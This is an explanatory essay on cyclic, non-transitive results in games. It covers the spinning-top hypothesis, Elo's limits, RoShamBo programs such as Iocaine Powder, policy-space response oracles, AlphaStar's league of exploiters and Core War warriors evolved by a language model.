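Tic-Tac-Toe lets players send 5.58 bits. Since 2 to the power 5.58 is about 47.8, for any 47-by-47 pattern, some set of Tic-Tac-Toe strategies produces it. In Go, the two players can divide the board and each fill the 180 points on their own half. They send messages by choosing among more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders for placing the stones. The designated loser then resigns. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In a ten-minute computer game at 60 actions a second, players can send 36,000 bits with tiny movements that don't affect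 the contest.

This proves that the cycles exist, but gives no reason to think that learners will meet them. The theorem allows any pattern, so it also guarantees a set of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ Go strategies with a perfect ranking. The strategies are also weak by construction, since a Go player who spends 180 moves spelling out a number would lose badly to anyone who ignored the code and attacked. Czarnecki and co-authors accept this. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that such strategies belong in the thick middle of the spinning top because they aim neither to win nor to lose.

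Another calculation for Tic-Tac-Toe comes closer to testing the spinning-top shape. It includes only players who search a given number of moves ahead, and measures how much they can still communicate. The guaranteed cycle length drops rapidly as the search gets deeper, but this is only a lower limit, and there can be far more cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues show this with a toy game in which players flip or guess a single bit. The game has only 161 strategies, so they could examine all of them. The full set forms a spinning top and contains clusters of 40 strategies, although the theorem guarantees only patterns of four.

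### How much a learner has to remember

A wide middle is an obstacle for a learner that only tries to beat its latest opponent. In the invented table, such a learner can keep cycling from W to Y to X and back to W, and never find V. It can even fall back to Z after Y.

The remedy is to remember several past strategies and beat all of them. Czarnecki and colleagues analyse this in layered games, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. The layers get larger up to the widest one and smaller above it. A learner in such a game could keep a fixed number of strategies, at each step adding one that beats them all and discarding the oldest.

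- The new strategy cannot come from below the highest layer in memory, because it would lose to the strategies from that layer.
- If it comes from that same layer, it must be one that is not yet in memory, because no strategy beats itself.
- The memory therefore fills up with different members of the layer. Once it holds the whole layer, the next strategy has to come from above.

A memory as large as the current layer is thus enough to ensure progress. A learner that starts below the widest layer needs a memory as large as that layer. The requirement shrinks above it, which may explain why a program that starts from good human play can use a simpler training method.

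Real games are not so neatly layered, but a weaker result holds for Nash clusters. A strategy that beats every member of a complete cluster must belong to a higher cluster, because the mixture defining a cluster does not lose on average to anything in that cluster or below it. This guarantees only one move upward, since the learner's memory may not cover the next cluster it reaches. Designers also have no easy way to determine how large the memory should be, because measuring the layers exactly would require working through the entire game.

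### Two thousand programs per game

Tic-Tac-Toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, so testing the hypothesis on real games requires a sample of strategies. For eight small board games, including Connect Four, 3×3 Hex and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Czarnecki and colleagues generated 2,000 programs per game. Of these, 950 searched up to nine moves ahead for a win, and 900 searched in the same way for moves that would lose. When the search did not reach the end of the game, about half of these programs chose at random, and the others counted the unfinished lines as draws. The remaining 150 used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many continuations. The researchers made 50 copies of each type with different random seeds so that the copies would play differently.

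Every pair of programs played twice, once with each side going first. After removing programs with identical results, the researchers had an average of about 1,000 per game. The ninth table came from 900 versions of AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II.

All nine tables had the predicted bulge in the middle, but some games designed for theorists did not. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing towards the top, because the best players have to be more unpredictable about how many units they send to each battlefield.

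The researchers also simulated learners that chose strategies from these tables. Each learner held a group of strategies, starting with the weakest, and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the current group on average. Small groups got stuck in cycles in all the real games. Above a critical size, groups reached the best strategies in nearly every case. The learners only picked from a finished list, so the experiment tests the effect of memory but not the difficulty of finding new strategies.

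The way the programs were generated could account for part of the shape. Tic-Tac-Toe lasts at most nine moves, so a program that searches nine moves ahead never chooses at random. Its 50 copies all play alike and count as one once duplicates are removed. The same is true of the most thorough programs that try to lose. Copies of shallower programs that fall back on random moves still differ from one another. This narrows both ends of the sample, whatever the full set of strategies looks like.

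AlphaStar raises a different problem, which Czarnecki and colleagues discuss. None of its versions tried to lose, so the bottom of the spinning top should be missing. It is present because later versions trained to beat the earliest ones, while the earliest ones never trained against the later ones. The table therefore reflects how AlphaStar learned at least as much as it reflects StarCraft.

Random tables can produce the shape too. As a simple model of a game of skill, Czarnecki and co-authors gave each imaginary strategy a rating from a bell curve and set each result to the difference in ratings plus random noise. The model also suggests that the bulge could appear just because a sample contains many middling strategies, even if there is nothing special about middling play. Most ratings on a bell curve are close to the average, so many strategies there are near enough in strength for noise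 to create cycles.

### Chess and Xiangqi players

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in games between people. They collected over a billion records from two websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month so that later, busier years would not dominate.

Few pairs of individuals play each other often enough to fill a table, so the researchers grouped players into bands by Elo rating, the standard measure of strength in chess, and treated each band as one strategy. A band's result against another was the average of its scores as white and as black, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If the sample had no games for one of these combinations, they used the score expected from the ratings.

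Cluster size and the number of three-cycles both peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, in every year from 2013 to 2020 on Lichess and in 2019 on the other site. Clusters never contained many more than 50 bands, and simulated learners with a memory of 50 bands or more reached the top. Sanjaya and co-authors suggest that the many counter-strategies at these ratings help explain why players complain of being stuck there.

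The consistency across years is evidence that the tables share a shape, but it is less clear what the shape means. Each rating band mixes attackers, defenders and other players, so averaging hides most cycles between styles. A cycle between bands means something stranger, such as players rated around 1500 beating those rated around 1550 on average. Gaps in the tables are filled with predicted scores, which always favor the higher-rated player. This makes the highest and lowest ratings look less cyclic, because players are scarce there and gaps are most likely.

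The range from 1300 to 1700 is also where most players are. Online rating systems usually start everyone at the same number, which keeps many people near the middle. The match between the two peaks therefore doesn't show that cycles hold players back.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, applied the same method to just over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from the website PlayOK, and also found the largest clusters at middling ratings. Chance is a much bigger problem with so few games. With 50 rating bands, there would be 1,225 pairs of bands and about eight games per pair. If two bands were 20 rating points apart and there were no draws, the lower-rated band would win most of the eight games 30% of the time, and the two would tie 27% of the time. If a coin toss decided which band came out ahead in each pair, a quarter of all groups of three bands would form a cycle.

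Li and co-authors also describe a cycle among three versions of a Xiangqi program from a single training run, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. They name the wrong players in the third match; for the results to form a cycle, the third version must have beaten the first. Each pair played at least 100 games. Two equal players could easily finish a match of that length 54–46, so the 54% win rate is weak evidence that one version was better than the other.

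### What an Elo rating can miss

The Elo system converts the difference between two players' ratings into a probability of winning. A 200-point lead gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, and a 400-point lead gives 10 to 1. These odds multiply, so if A is a 3.2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3.2-to-1 favourite over C, then A should be a 10-to-1 favourite over C.

The Elo model rules out cycles, but it also rules out many contests that have a clear ranking. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives a family of three-player examples. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. The correct order is 1, 2, 3. But Elo ratings fitted to a full set of results rank players by overall win rate, which is 70% for player 2 and 55% for player 1. Elo therefore puts player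 2 first and wrongly predicts that player 2 will usually beat player 1. A designer who saw the lower-rated player keep winning might wrongly conclude that the game is cyclic.

Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player two numbers, strength and consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite, but an inconsistent player's results stay closer to even against both strong and weak opponents. The same formula can represent a cycle if the numbers are less restricted. On the tables from the spinning-top study, it predicted missing results better than Elo, with the largest improvement in games considered cyclic, such as Blotto.

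They also applied it to individual human players, which avoids the problem of rating bands. Their chess data contained 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players, one rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern was fully transitive. A ranking fitted StarCraft II players less well, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

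The chess result is consistent with a narrow tip, but it doesn't test the wide middle because the data exclude average players. The method also captures only the largest pattern in the results, so it could miss smaller cycles. Still, it needed so many games per pair that tables based on only a few may be unreliable.

Single ratings remain common in AI research. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranks language-model agents by Elo across a range of games, then adds a profile of each model's abilities because games require different skills. Fifteen AI researchers scored how much each game depends on each of six abilities. Such a profile can explain why one model is better at poker and another at chess, but finding a cycle within a game still requires the results between every pair of models.

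### Why similar players are easier to rank

Most possible sets of results contain cycles, but most real contests are close to a ranking. Even in elections, where theorists have long worried about cycles in voters' collective preferences, studies found cycles in only about 10% of 265 cases, usually ones with few voters. *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity* (Cebra and Strang, 2022) offers an explanation that does not depend on the game being designed for fun. If results change smoothly with the players' traits, players with similar traits almost always form a ranking.

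A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Over a small range of traits, one player's advantage over another is therefore nearly the difference between their scores, and differences between scores cannot form a cycle.

Rock-paper-scissors itself provides an example. Take three players close to player A's mixture of half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
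|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rock | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| Extra paper | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Extra scissors | 49% | 24% | 27% |

The player with extra paper beats the player with extra rock by 0.0084 a round, and the player with extra rock beats the player with extra scissors by the same amount. The player with extra scissors also loses to the player with extra paper, by 0.0141 a round, whereas in a cycle it would win. All three players play a lot of rock, so more paper is better and more scissors is worse. The usual cycle returns only when the players' mixtures differ from A's by about 17 times as much.

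When the same small changes are made to the equilibrium mixture of one-third each, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, each by 0.0009 a round. Making the players more alike shrinks these margins but never turns the cycle into a ranking, because no action is better than another at the equilibrium.

*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) proves both parts in general. Away from such a balance point, halving the spread of traits cuts the cyclic share of the results to about a quarter or less, and the probability of a complete ranking approaches 1 as the spread shrinks. Cycles can survive if the population gathers around an equilibrium in the interior of the range of traits and the players differ in more than one trait. In the 2022 simulations, populations that evolved by competing became more alike and easier to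 rank, even when they started almost entirely cyclic.

This suggests another reason for the narrow tip of the spinning top. Strong programs may form a ranking because training has made them similar, rather than because the game has no cycles at that level. It also fits Blotto, the exception, where the best strategy is a balanced mixture. But the theorem may not apply well to board games, where a tiny change to a program can alter one move and turn a win into a loss.

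If high-level play has few cycles, a champion should be safe from most unfamiliar opponents, but if the champions are merely alike, a player with a different style might still beat them. Cebra and Strang point to Go, where DeepMind's programs fit a ranking but a more varied set of agents was highly cyclic. Some agents beat superhuman Go programs but lose to human amateurs.

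## Repeated rock-paper-scissors between programs and between people

Over a thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors against the same opponent, players reveal habits that each can try to exploit. No action is better than the others, so any lasting advantage has to come from predicting well or being hard to predict. Programmers have competed at this game since 1999, and researchers have studied how groups of people play it.

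### The RoShamBo competitions

Darse Billings, a researcher at the University of Alberta, organised two international competitions for programs that play rock-paper-scissors, also called RoShamBo, in September 1999 and July 2000. Every program played every other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each program had access to all the earlier moves of the match but not to its opponent's identity, and it retained no information between matches.

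A program's score in a match was the number of rounds it won minus the number it lost. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (Bédard-Couture and Kharma, 2019) explains that a score between −50 and +50 counted as a draw. Two players choosing at random finish outside that range only about 5% of the time. One ranking added the scores from all matches, which rewarded heavy wins over weak opponents. The other, Best of the Best, counted only matches won.

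Billings deliberately added weak programs, or "dummy bots" (Billings, 2000). One always played rock, one rotated through the three actions, and another followed the digits of pi. Others reacted to the opponent, for example by playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move.

Because of these programs, equal mixing could not win. A random player averages zero against every opponent, while a program that detects an opponent always playing rock can win nearly 1,000 points. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, a series of newsgroup posts, Billings (1999) refused random entries and warned that they would finish in the middle of the rankings anyway.

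Some readers of the newsgroup expected the result to be mostly luck. They argued that any predictable program can be beaten, so the winner would be whichever program happened to suit the field. Billings replied that strong programs would beat a large field of weaker ones whatever its exact composition. Another reader asked why, in that case, the competition needed weak programs planted in it.

The 1999 result supported Billings. Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won all 25 runs of the open tournament and came first in all six sets of 25 runs for Best of the Best, according to the contest report that Boing Boing (2002) quoted. Lucky draws can't explain so many wins, but a good fit with this particular field could, because the entrants were the same each time.

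The programmer Tim Dierks worked out how the computer generated its random numbers and won every round against even the random player. Billings congratulated Dierks but barred the program. Choosing each move with equal probability is safe only if opponents cannot reproduce the random numbers.

### How Iocaine Powder worked

The program Iocaine Powder is named after the poison in *The Princess Bride*, where two characters try to out-think each other over which cup contains it. It combined several predictors, according to *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023). One guessed at random and another counted how often each action had occurred. The rest used history matching, with six different lengths of history. This method looks for an earlier point in the match where the latest few moves also occurred, and predicts that the same move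 will follow again.

A good prediction can still fail if the opponent anticipates the response. Iocaine Powder therefore derived several strategies from each prediction, using the level-*k* rotation. The blog post *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* (2025) works through an example in which the predictor expects rock:

| Assumption about the opponent | Opponent's move | Reply |
|---|---|---|
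| Doesn't anticipate the program | Rock | Paper |
| Expects the program to play paper | Scissors | Rock |
| Expects the program to play rock | Paper | Scissors |

Another step of reasoning leads back to paper, so three strategies are enough. The program also applied each predictor to its own past moves, in case the opponent was using the same method. If the predictor predicts that the program will play paper, the opponent will choose scissors, so the program should play rock. Rotating this reply gives two more strategies, for a total of six per predictor.

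Together, these strategies cover all three actions, so they are useless without a way to choose among them. Iocaine Powder tracked how well each strategy would have done so far and used the most successful one. Fictitious play keeps similar running totals for the three actions rather than for strategies.

Suppose the opponent always plays whatever beats the program's most frequent move, which is rock. The frequency predictor, applied to the program's own moves, predicts rock, so the opponent will play paper, which scissors beats. The strategy that makes this calculation wins round after round and soon has the best record. One of the dummy bots played like this opponent, much as a fictitious player would, and the program that did best against it won by an average of 999 points in 1,000 rounds.

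Choosing by past success also protects the program against an opponent that anticipates all its predictions. The strategies based on those predictions build up losses, while random guessing stays near zero, so the program switches to random guessing.

### Greenberg and the programs that followed

Andrzej Nagorko's program Greenberg won the second competition. It kept Iocaine Powder's design and added more predictors with better history matching. Its code is public but undocumented, so Bédard-Couture and Kharma could not determine exactly what else had changed.

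Entrants to the second competition could read Iocaine Powder's source code and practise against winners from the first. Iocaine Powder still finished third, behind two programs, Greenberg and Doug Meserve's Meminator, according to the ICGA's *Roshambo* page.

Lanctot and colleagues' results show no sign that Greenberg gained its advantage over Iocaine Powder by becoming weaker against older programs, as might happen if the contest were cycling. The researchers played 43 tournament programs against one another, with 1,000 matches per pair. Greenberg won by an average of 288 points a match, and Iocaine Powder by 255. No program beat Greenberg by more than 3.6 points on average, and none beat Iocaine Powder by more than 5.0.

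The succession therefore looks like cumulative improvement. However, the 43 programs are Greenberg and the entrants in the first competition, so the table does not show how Greenberg did against its other rivals from 2000.

Byron Knoll reopened the contest as a website in 2011, again with matches of 1,000 rounds. According to RPS Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the top entries win 80% to 90% of their matches, while random play wins about half. When Bédard-Couture and Kharma looked at the leaderboard, the second-place program was very similar to Iocaine Powder but had more levels of strategy selection, and the best neural network ranked 39th.

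That is further evidence that programmers built on the old winner instead of replacing it. But the leaderboard is an imperfect measure of strength. Authors can submit as many versions of a program as they like, and a hundred copies of one good program would lower the rankings of the programs it beats. Many authors also publish their code, so a newcomer can tune a program to beat the existing ones.

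### A benchmark with two measures

Lanctot and colleagues used the 43 programs to test learning agents. They measured an agent's average score against a randomly chosen program, and its average loss to whichever of the 43 did best against it. They then subtracted the loss from the average score to get a combined score.

| Agent | Average score | Worst loss | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
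| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, trained on the 43 programs | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Best no-regret learner | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Russrocker4 | 172.3 | 529.8 | −357.4 |
| Random play | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 |

Russrocker4 shows why one measure is not enough. It finished fourth in the 1999 competition and has a good average, but one program in the field beats it by 530 points a match.

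The worst loss in the table is a lower limit on exploitability, because an opponent outside the 43 might win by more. When Lanctot and colleagues trained reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards, to beat each program separately, the average loss rose from 316 to 420 points. Any program that makes no random choices would lose all 1,000 rounds to an opponent running an exact copy of it.

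### How the learning agents did

Reinforcement learners that trained only against another learner of the same kind never averaged more than 18 points. The best of them became hard to exploit but had not learned to exploit an opponent that always chose rock, having never faced one.

PopRL trained against both the tournament programs and another PopRL agent. It learned to exploit weaknesses by playing the programs, and the other agent exploited it when it became predictable. This is similar to Johanson and co-authors' method for building cautious exploiters in poker. PopRL also had to identify its opponent during training, which helped it respond.

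PopRL earned slightly more than Iocaine Powder on average but was easier to exploit, so its combined score was lower. It also had an advantage because it trained on the same programs it was later tested against. In a separate experiment, Lanctot and colleagues trained an agent on 33 programs and tested it on the other ten. It averaged 120 to 130 points a match, compared with about 220 for an agent that trained on all 43. Much of the second agent's skill therefore came from having trained against those particular opponents.

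The no-regret learners started each match with no knowledge of the field. When they ignored the order of moves, they averaged between 48 and 67 points. Lanctot and colleagues then gave them a separate learner for each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round, which raised the averages to between 165 and 178 but also the worst losses to between 48 and 91. When the learners used the last two rounds, the averages hardly changed and the worst losses grew to between 100 and 155, so the extra memory mostly gave opponents more habits to exploit.

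The best version instead chose among simple rules based on the last round, such as repeating the opponent's move or playing the move that beats it. It kept nearly all of the gain, and its worst loss was only 16.

The language models were from the 2022 Chinchilla family and had no special training for the game. Each model predicted the opponent's next move from the match history, and the agent played the move that would beat it. The average score rose only from 177 with the 1-billion-parameter model to 201 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but the worst loss fell from 175 to 46.

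Larger models were much harder for these programs to exploit, though none of the 43 programs was written to exploit a language model. The agent always chose the most likely prediction, so an opponent with a copy of the model could have won every round. Chinchilla is now several generations old, and its scores are a poor guide to current models, which can reason before each move or write their own prediction program.

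### Does the ranking depend on the field?

The newsgroup dispute over the mix of entrants came up again in a much later tournament. The supplement to *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 500-round matches among 54 agents of 18 types. The agents included frequency counters, decision trees and small neural networks that kept learning during play. None was a language model, although some used the transformer design on which language models are based.

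A small recurrent network, which processes the moves in order, finished first among the 54 agents. In a smaller pool of 19, another kind of neural network scored more than four times as much as the recurrent one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Because both pools contained the same 18 types of agent in similar proportions, differences in the agents' settings and chance could explain part of the change in ranking.

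A pool of nine agents that leaves out the easiest opponents is a better test of Billings's claim. The same type of recurrent network finished first in this pool and in the full tournament, but the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.52, so the claim held for the winner but much less well for the agents below it.

Deng, Xu and colleagues also counted 177 cycles of three among the 18 types. If coin tosses decided each pairing, about 204 of the 816 possible groups of three would be cycles. The margins in the strongest cycles are too large to be chance, since each win in the top one averages at least 37 points over 500 rounds. Many of the other cycles have much smaller margins and could be noise.

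Random play ranked seventh on points in the pool of 19 but first under α-Rank, which estimates how common each type of agent would be if successful types kept replacing the others. An agent that scores heavily against weak opponents loses this advantage once they disappear, while random play never loses much to any opponent.

### Safety is unusually cheap here

In rock-paper-scissors, everyone knows the equilibrium strategy, and a losing program can switch to it immediately. In a large game, players may not know a safe strategy or be able to compute one. A mistake in rock-paper-scissors also loses only one round, whereas one successful exploit can decide a game of Go.

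The game also has no inherently good or bad moves, so the competitions could reward better prediction but could not test the spinning-top hypothesis's prediction that cycles become rarer as players learn to choose better moves. They also could not show how far an escalation would go, because the rules allowed only about one second of computing per match.

### How people play

People find it hard to be unpredictable without dice or a similar aid. In the 1999 newsgroup discussion, Perry Friedman described a program that people could play online. It made no random choices after its first move, so a person who worked out its rule could have beaten it every time. Only 16 of the 43 people who had played it for 500 rounds were ahead, even though the program recorded each person's best result. The players were volunteers, and Friedman had written the program, so this is informal evidence.

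Players often repeat an action after a win and change it after a loss. The psychologist Benjamin Dyson describes this pattern in the University of Alberta's *The science of rock, paper, scissors*.

This habit can make a group cycle even if nobody tries to predict what others will play. Suppose a large group is paired at random, with half playing rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. Players who win or draw repeat their action, and losers switch to one of the other two at random. Scissors players lose half the time because half their opponents play rock, while rock and paper players each lose a quarter of the time. In the next round, 47% play rock, 31% paper and 22% scissors. The group has started moving from rock towards paper, as it would if the players were deliberately exploiting rock.

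In a very large group, these swings would die out, shrinking by about 13% a round near the equilibrium. In a small group, chance results keep restarting them.

Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou found cycling of this kind in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014). They put 360 students into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, with new random pairs every round. A draw paid 1 and a loss 0, while a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the treatment. In all five treatments, the equilibrium is to play each move with equal probability.

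Overall, the players chose each action about a third of the time, as the equilibrium predicts. But the groups drifted persistently from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each cycle took tens of rounds, and random movement hid much of the drift. A model in which players react to their last win, loss or draw accounted for the cycling. The finding therefore shows that people's choices depend on recent outcomes, but not that they were modelling their opponents.

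Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins saw much clearer cycles in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2014). Groups of eight played in continuous time, with each person constantly earning points against the whole group. A coloured display showed which choices currently earned the most points. When players could change their mixtures only gradually, the groups cycled in the direction and at about the speed that standard learning models predict. When they could change instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control treatments with separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent. Clear feedback and gradual movement therefore seem to make cycles much easier to see.

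Nash equilibrium predicted the average choices fairly well, but the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP) accounted for some patterns that the equilibrium did not, so neither theory was clearly better.

An earlier experiment by the same three economists, *Testing the TASP* (2010), separated the predictions more sharply by adding a fourth action called Dumb. In equilibrium, players choose Dumb half the time, but TASP predicts that they will never choose it when learning leads away from the equilibrium. Players chose it least often in the unstable game with high payoffs, as learning theory predicts, but the frequency was still well above zero. Their average play lay between the two predictions.

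## Game agents trained against their own exploiters

Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. A copy is always available and about equally strong, but it exposes only the weaknesses that the current version can exploit, so training can cycle through the same strategies. The usual remedy is to store old versions and keep training against them. Some researchers also train separate agents solely to exploit the main one.

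How much this helps depends on the game. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues prove in *Pick Your Battles* (2021) that if results depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, any small change that helps a learner against one opponent helps it against all of them. Every opponent then pushes the learner in the same direction, and only the strength of the push differs. Under the Elo formula, that strength is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the learner's chance of winning. This is 0.25 against an equal opponent and 0.0099 against one who wins 99% of the time. In a cyclic game, opponents can push the learner in conflicting directions. Training against rock moves a learner towards paper, which makes it worse against scissors, so the choice of opponents affects what it learns as well as how fast.

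### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues turned the remedy into a general procedure in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They called it policy-space response oracles. A policy is a complete strategy, and an oracle is any method that finds a good response to given opponents. The procedure is a loop:

1. Each player starts with a single stored strategy, random play.
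2. Simulated games between all the stored strategies fill a table of average payoffs.
3. A solver picks a mixture of stored strategies for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium of the table.
4. Each player trains a new strategy against the opponent's mixture. The mixture stays fixed during training, so any standard reinforcement-learning method will do.
5. The new strategies join the stored ones, and the loop returns to step 2.

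Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players start with only rock. The best response is paper. Once paper is added to the table, the equilibrium is for both to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. Once all three are in the table, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability. No response earns more than zero on average against that mixture, so the loop can stop.

If the solver instead put all its weight on the newest strategy, the next response after scissors would be rock, and the cycle would repeat forever. Spreading the weight evenly over all stored strategies gives a version of fictitious play.

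The table takes more computation to fill as the number of players grows. If each has 100 stored strategies, two players need 10,000 table entries and three need a million. A more serious problem is that the loop reaches an equilibrium of the full game only if the oracle finds a better response whenever one exists. In a large game, the oracle is usually a neural network that learns by trial and error. If it finds no exploit, there may be none, or training may have missed one. Researchers are still trying new kinds of oracle, and in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the responses as program code.

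### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, described how they trained AlphaStar in a league of past and current agents. All the agents began by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games, and then learned by playing one another. From time to time each added a frozen copy of itself to the league. There were three kinds:

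- Main agents were the ones the researchers wanted to end up with. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past players from the whole league, and 15% on past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents, practising on older versions if they rarely won. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, it added a copy to the league and started again from the imitation stage.
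- League exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player in the league. They also added copies on reaching 70% or running out of time, but restarted only a quarter of the time.

An exploiter only has to expose a weakness in the main agents, which they then have to fix. It can do this without being a good all-round player.

Most past opponents teach a main agent little because it already beats them, so the league did not choose among them evenly. If *x* is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the usual rule gives that opponent a weight of 1 − *x* raised to some power. An alternative weight, *x*(1 − *x*), favours opponents of similar strength. It is the same expression as the size of the lesson under the Elo formula, and the league used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling. With three past opponents and a power of 2, the rules would divide the games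 like this:

| Agent's chance of winning | Even choice | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The league eventually held almost 900 players. If opponents were chosen uniformly at random, a main agent would meet any particular exploiter in about one game in 900, and could lose to it every time with almost no effect on its average win rate.

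To find out what the exploiters contributed, Vinyals and co-authors repeated the training on a smaller scale, with one map and one of the game's three playable races. They measured the main agents' Elo ratings and how well each league as a whole performed against a rival population when both sides used their optimal mix of agents.

| League | Elo of main agents | League's performance |
|---|---|---|
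| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 Elo points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the version trained without exploiters.

Another test compared ways of choosing opponents without exploiters. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1519, nearly as high as the mixed scheme's 1540. But its win rate against its hardest past version averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the schemes that used stored opponents. At a typical moment, the self-play agent was losing to some earlier version of itself. Training only on an even mixture of past versions prevented most of this forgetting of how to beat earlier versions, but slowed learning so much that the rating was just 1143.

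The full league does not seem to have cycled. Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium among all the players that existed at each point, and most of its weight was on recent players. The main agents also improved over time against separate test opponents that followed particular human strategies. But much of the variety came from human data. In the small-scale tests, an agent trained without it had a rating of only 149.

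Twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 specialised chips, or about 16,900 chip-days in total. The resulting agent, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. Its opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they had no chance to study it. Vinyals and co-authors say the test did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play.

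### Weaknesses the league missed

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues pointed out that some strong human players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One was the Cannon Rush, in which a player builds gun towers beside the opponent's base early in the game.

Huang and co-authors rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters became less effective as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues had also seen the main exploiters decline, and took it as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. But the Cannon Rush losses suggest that weaknesses remained and that the exploiters had stopped finding them, which would also lower the exploiters' win rate.

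The new system, ROA-Star, gives many exploiters a specific plan instead of leaving them to search freely. Some refine the strategies that already work best for the main agent. Others follow build orders that the main agent carries out badly. ROA-Star also learns to predict the opponent's hidden forces and earns a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and a rebuilt AlphaStar for ten days with equal computing, then played the main agents against every model from both leagues. ROA-Star's lowest win rate was 44%, compared with 1% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. The rebuilt version had far less training than the original, so the 1% doesn't apply to the agent that played online. Each ROA-Star agent used 2,400 simultaneous games instead of the original AlphaStar's 16,000, and about a fifth as many training steps per second, which is a smaller reduction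 than the orders of magnitude mentioned in the abstract.

Huang and co-authors also had three professionals play ROA-Star 20 times each, using any strategy they liked, a test that AlphaStar had lacked. The agent finished 12–8 against one and 10–10 against the other two. It had led all three early on, so it must have lost more of the later games than it won against the two who drew level. The professionals found no strategy that beat it consistently, but they learned how to play against it within 20 games.

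### Core War

A StarCraft league takes too much compute to repeat dozens of times, so it is hard to tell which features of a run are accidents. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a contest small enough to run 96 times. In the programming game Core War, short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite any part of memory, including its opponents' code. If it plants a particular instruction where an opponent's process is about to execute, that process dies. The last warrior running wins.

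In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and repeatedly edited warriors. The one that did best in a battle with the champions of earlier rounds became the new champion and never changed again. The old champions all fought in the same battle, so the search did not use a solver to weight them, unlike policy-space response oracles. To avoid settling on one idea too early, the search kept the best warrior for each combination of the number of processes it started and the amount of memory it used.

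Kumar and colleagues first evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these warriors, 96% lost to or drew with at least one specialist. But the average specialist beat or drew with only 28% of them, so these exploiters were as narrow as those built for Texas hold'em.

They then ran the contest for many rounds from 96 different starting warriors, varying how many past champions each newcomer faced. Raising this number from one to ten reduced three-way cycles among the champions by 77%.

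Part of that drop follows from the training goal. In any cycle of three champions, the newest must lose to one of the other two, so a champion that beat all its predecessors one-on-one could never complete a cycle with them. Training against a longer history selects for something close to that, although it tests the warriors in a group battle.

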